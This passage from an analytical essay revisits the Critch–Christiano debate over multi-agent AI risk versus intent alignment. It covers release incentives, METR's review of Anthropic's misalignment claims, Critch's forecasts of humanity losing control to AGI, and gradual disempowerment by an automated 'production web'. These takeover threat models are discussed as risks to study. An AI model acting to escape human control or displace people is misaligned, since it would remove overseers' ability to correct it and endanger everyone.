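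Shulman, like Kosoy, thought aligned systems could do the technical work on cooperation later. In 2020, Critch had called it "a terrible idea" to leave questions of social choice to future AI systems, because people who had not studied the questions would be less able to judge the answers. That is a strong reason for some people to study the subject, but not for most newcomers to do so, because fifty experts might be enough to check a proposal that would have taken thousands of people to invent.

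Shah's advice in the *Alignment Newsletter* was more moderate. He thought that, all else equal, a technical researcher in 2021 would do more good by working on intent alignment. But he expected this difference to matter less than which topic the researcher found more interesting.

### Whether reliability is a threshold or a trade-off

Much of Critch's case depends on how companies decide when to release a system. He thought reliability mattered so much to them that it could be treated as the only factor. A company would release its system once it was reliable enough, so research on reliability would change the release date but hardly change the system. Christiano thought companies would weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed, in which case research could make the released system more reliable.

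Suppose a system starts with scores of 50 for reliability and 50 for speed, and both rise by 10 points a year. Extra research adds 10 points to reliability at the start. The table compares a company that waits until reliability reaches 90 with one that waits until the two scores add up to 180.

| Release rule | Extra research | Time to release | Reliability | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability of 90 | No | 4 years | 90 | 90 |
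| Reliability of 90 | Yes | 3 years | 90 | 80 |
| Total of 180 | No | 4 years | 90 | 90 |
| Total of 180 | Yes | 3.5 years | 95 | 85 |

The research only brings the release forward by a year under the first rule. Under the second, it brings the release forward by half a year but also makes the system safer. So even on Christiano's account, society loses some time to prepare, and whether the added safety is worth the lost time depends on what people would have done with the extra months.

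Christiano thought the production web story contradicted the first rule, since its companies accept less well-aligned systems for their speed. Even the threshold Critch offered in reply, competitive advantage, requires a company to consider speed. A fast system that earns an extra $10 million and makes $4 million worth of mistakes meets the threshold, while a slower one that earns an extra $2 million and makes $3 million worth of mistakes fails, even though its mistakes cost less. Critch's threshold is much closer to Christiano's trade-off than either of them acknowledged.

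It still supports Critch's main worry, because neither calculation includes harm to anyone outside the company. David Krueger, his co-author on the 2020 report, developed this point in a talk called *Sociotechnical AI safety*. Nobody wants to use a very badly aligned system, but as alignment improves, the system becomes useful enough to be worth releasing before it becomes trustworthy. Krueger called this stage the "ditch of danger".

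Krueger imagined a system that would earn its owner a billion dollars but had a one in a million chance of killing everyone. With about 8 billion people alive, that is 8,000 deaths on average. The owner, whose own chance of dying is only one in a million, might accept that risk for the money even though society should not. But if people will release half-aligned systems anyway, more alignment research could shorten the dangerous period. Krueger instead wanted more technical work that supports governance, and thought people might have to forgo much of AI for a long time.

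Critch and Christiano left the question of release dates open, partly because confidentiality agreements covered much of what companies planned. Both thought that better cooperation would help with nearly every existential risk, and that AI research aimed at cooperation could be worthwhile. They agreed that improving cooperation was probably more promising than giving people bigger brains, but less promising than giving people and institutions more accurate beliefs.

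Critch also said that people were failing to cooperate on alignment and needed to be good at both cooperation and alignment. He denied thinking that cooperation itself was the problem. Christiano said this meant they broadly agreed. Critch added that, for any given release date, better alignment methods would be good and would complement better methods of cooperation.

### Whether companies solved alignment on their own

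Critch said he would change his mind if large companies stopped trying to make their systems do what the companies want. They have not stopped, but their progress does not show that they can solve the problem without outside help.

Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined this claim in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. It considered Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. If limited ability is what keeps the risk low, that protection will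 weaken as models become more capable.

Critch was right that companies would put great effort into one-to-one alignment. He claimed only that they would pay for enough of it to sell their products, and the early sale of ChatGPT fits that claim. But the sale also counts against using the claim to steer newcomers away from one-to-one alignment research, because a system can be good enough to sell long before anyone could trust it with much greater power.

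### Whether multi-agent safety stayed neglected

In the 2021 comments, Critch also predicted that researchers concerned with existential risk would neglect multi/multi delegation for at least another three to five years, that is, until at least 2024 to 2026.

The field began to organise soon afterwards. Allan Dafoe and colleagues published *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* in December 2020, a month after Critch's ratings. The Cooperative AI Foundation followed in 2021, with a $15 million philanthropic commitment to support research on how AI systems and people can cooperate. In 2025 it published *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, written by more than forty researchers. The experiments with nine-agent programming teams, shared clinics and binding contracts all came in 2026.

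Critch's forecast therefore looks about right. Researchers had a foundation and a list of problems early on, but much of the experimental work on groups of capable language-model agents appeared only at the end of the period it covered, partly because earlier models were too weak to make such experiments informative. A researcher who took his advice in 2021 would have had little competition but would have had to study much simpler systems.

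Critch's argument about commercial incentives now applies to some of this research too. A company that sells teams of agents needs them to share work without losing information or undoing one another's changes. In his ratings, Critch expected the neglect of multi-agent reinforcement learning to fall to zero by 2030. Companies have much less reason to study how their customers' agents affect people who are not customers. A newcomer looking for a neglected problem would probably do better to choose that question than "multi-agent AI" in general.

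### Critch's later position

By June 2024, Critch had broadened his complaint about alignment to cover every technical field. He argued in *Safety isn't safety without a social model* (Critch, 2024) that whether any area of research helps humanity depends on how people apply it, including alignment and technical safety. He wanted researchers to form an explicit picture of who would use their ideas and what for, and said he was not for or against any particular area. This request is easier to accept than a score of 1 out of 10, and it applies equally to research on cooperation, which companies could use to form cartels.

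In October 2024 he published much more pessimistic forecasts in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*. He estimated a chance of about 35 percent that humanity would lose control of one of the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) systems and die out as a result. He gave a further 50 percent chance that people would survive that stage but gradually give up control of the Earth, until pollution, resource depletion or war killed them. That left a 15 percent chance of survival. In 2021 he had put the chance of a unipolar takeover at most at about 3 percent and that of a multipolar race to the bottom at 10 percent or more, although the categories in the two forecasts don't match exactly.

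These numbers explain why he still gave priority to the later danger. If humanity has a 65 percent chance of surviving the first stage and a 15 percent chance of surviving both, its chance of surviving the second stage after reaching it is 15/65, or about 23 percent. Halving the first risk would raise overall survival from 15 to only about 19 percent, because humanity would still probably not survive the second stage. Halving the second risk would raise overall survival to 40 percent.

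Someone who thought the second stage only 10 percent likely to be fatal would reach the opposite conclusion. The overall chance of survival would start at 58.5 percent. Halving the first risk would raise it to about 74 percent, while halving the second would raise it to only about 62 percent. As Christiano and Shah had suspected in 2020, the choice of research depends heavily on these estimates, and nobody has a reliable way to make them.

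Critch had also changed his account of why people would let the second disaster happen. In the 2021 stories, boards wanted to survive but failed to agree. In the healthtech post, he expected 1 to 10 percent of people to accept machines replacing humanity, an attitude he called "successionism". Some might value a goal or an AI companion more than human survival, and others might think humanity deserved to end. Obedient AI would help these people get what they wanted, so it would not protect everyone else from them.

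This avoids the objection that the companies are failing their owners, because these owners knowingly accept the result. But it makes the story depend on a small minority prevailing over everyone who wants to live, including governments with loyal advisers. Critch estimated from conversations with hundreds of colleagues that more than 1 percent of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10 percent, were comfortable with human extinction in the service of other goals. Those conversations were not a survey, and people's remarks about what humanity deserves are poor evidence of what they would do.

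A commenter asked why gradual automation would be the cause of extinction, since technology advanced enough to replace the whole economy could probably kill everyone faster in other ways. Critch agreed about extinctions completed within the next decade, but said he was also describing slower ones.

By then his own work had moved away from research on cooperation. He had gone from the control problem to the theory of programs that can read each other's code, then to video games in which AI systems look after others, and finally to business, where he, Jaan Tallinn and Nick Hay had founded a company that uses AI to help patients. He still spent a day or a day and a half a week on loss of control, which he thought had become much more urgent since he began, but also much less neglected.

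He reasoned that mining, construction and manufacturing can serve machines, but healthcare, farming and education serve people. If the industries that serve people grow strong enough, they will have a commercial interest in laws that keep people alive. He preferred healthcare partly because better medicine in one country is less likely to alarm its rivals than better weapons or more persuasive media.

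The plan gives some companies a reason to resist the production web, and the 2021 stories included no such reason. Its weakness is that hospitals depend on people, or their governments and insurers, being able to pay. If automated companies owned most of the economy and sold mainly to each other, the industries that serve people would lose customers and political influence. Those industries would have to secure the laws that protect people while their customers still had money.
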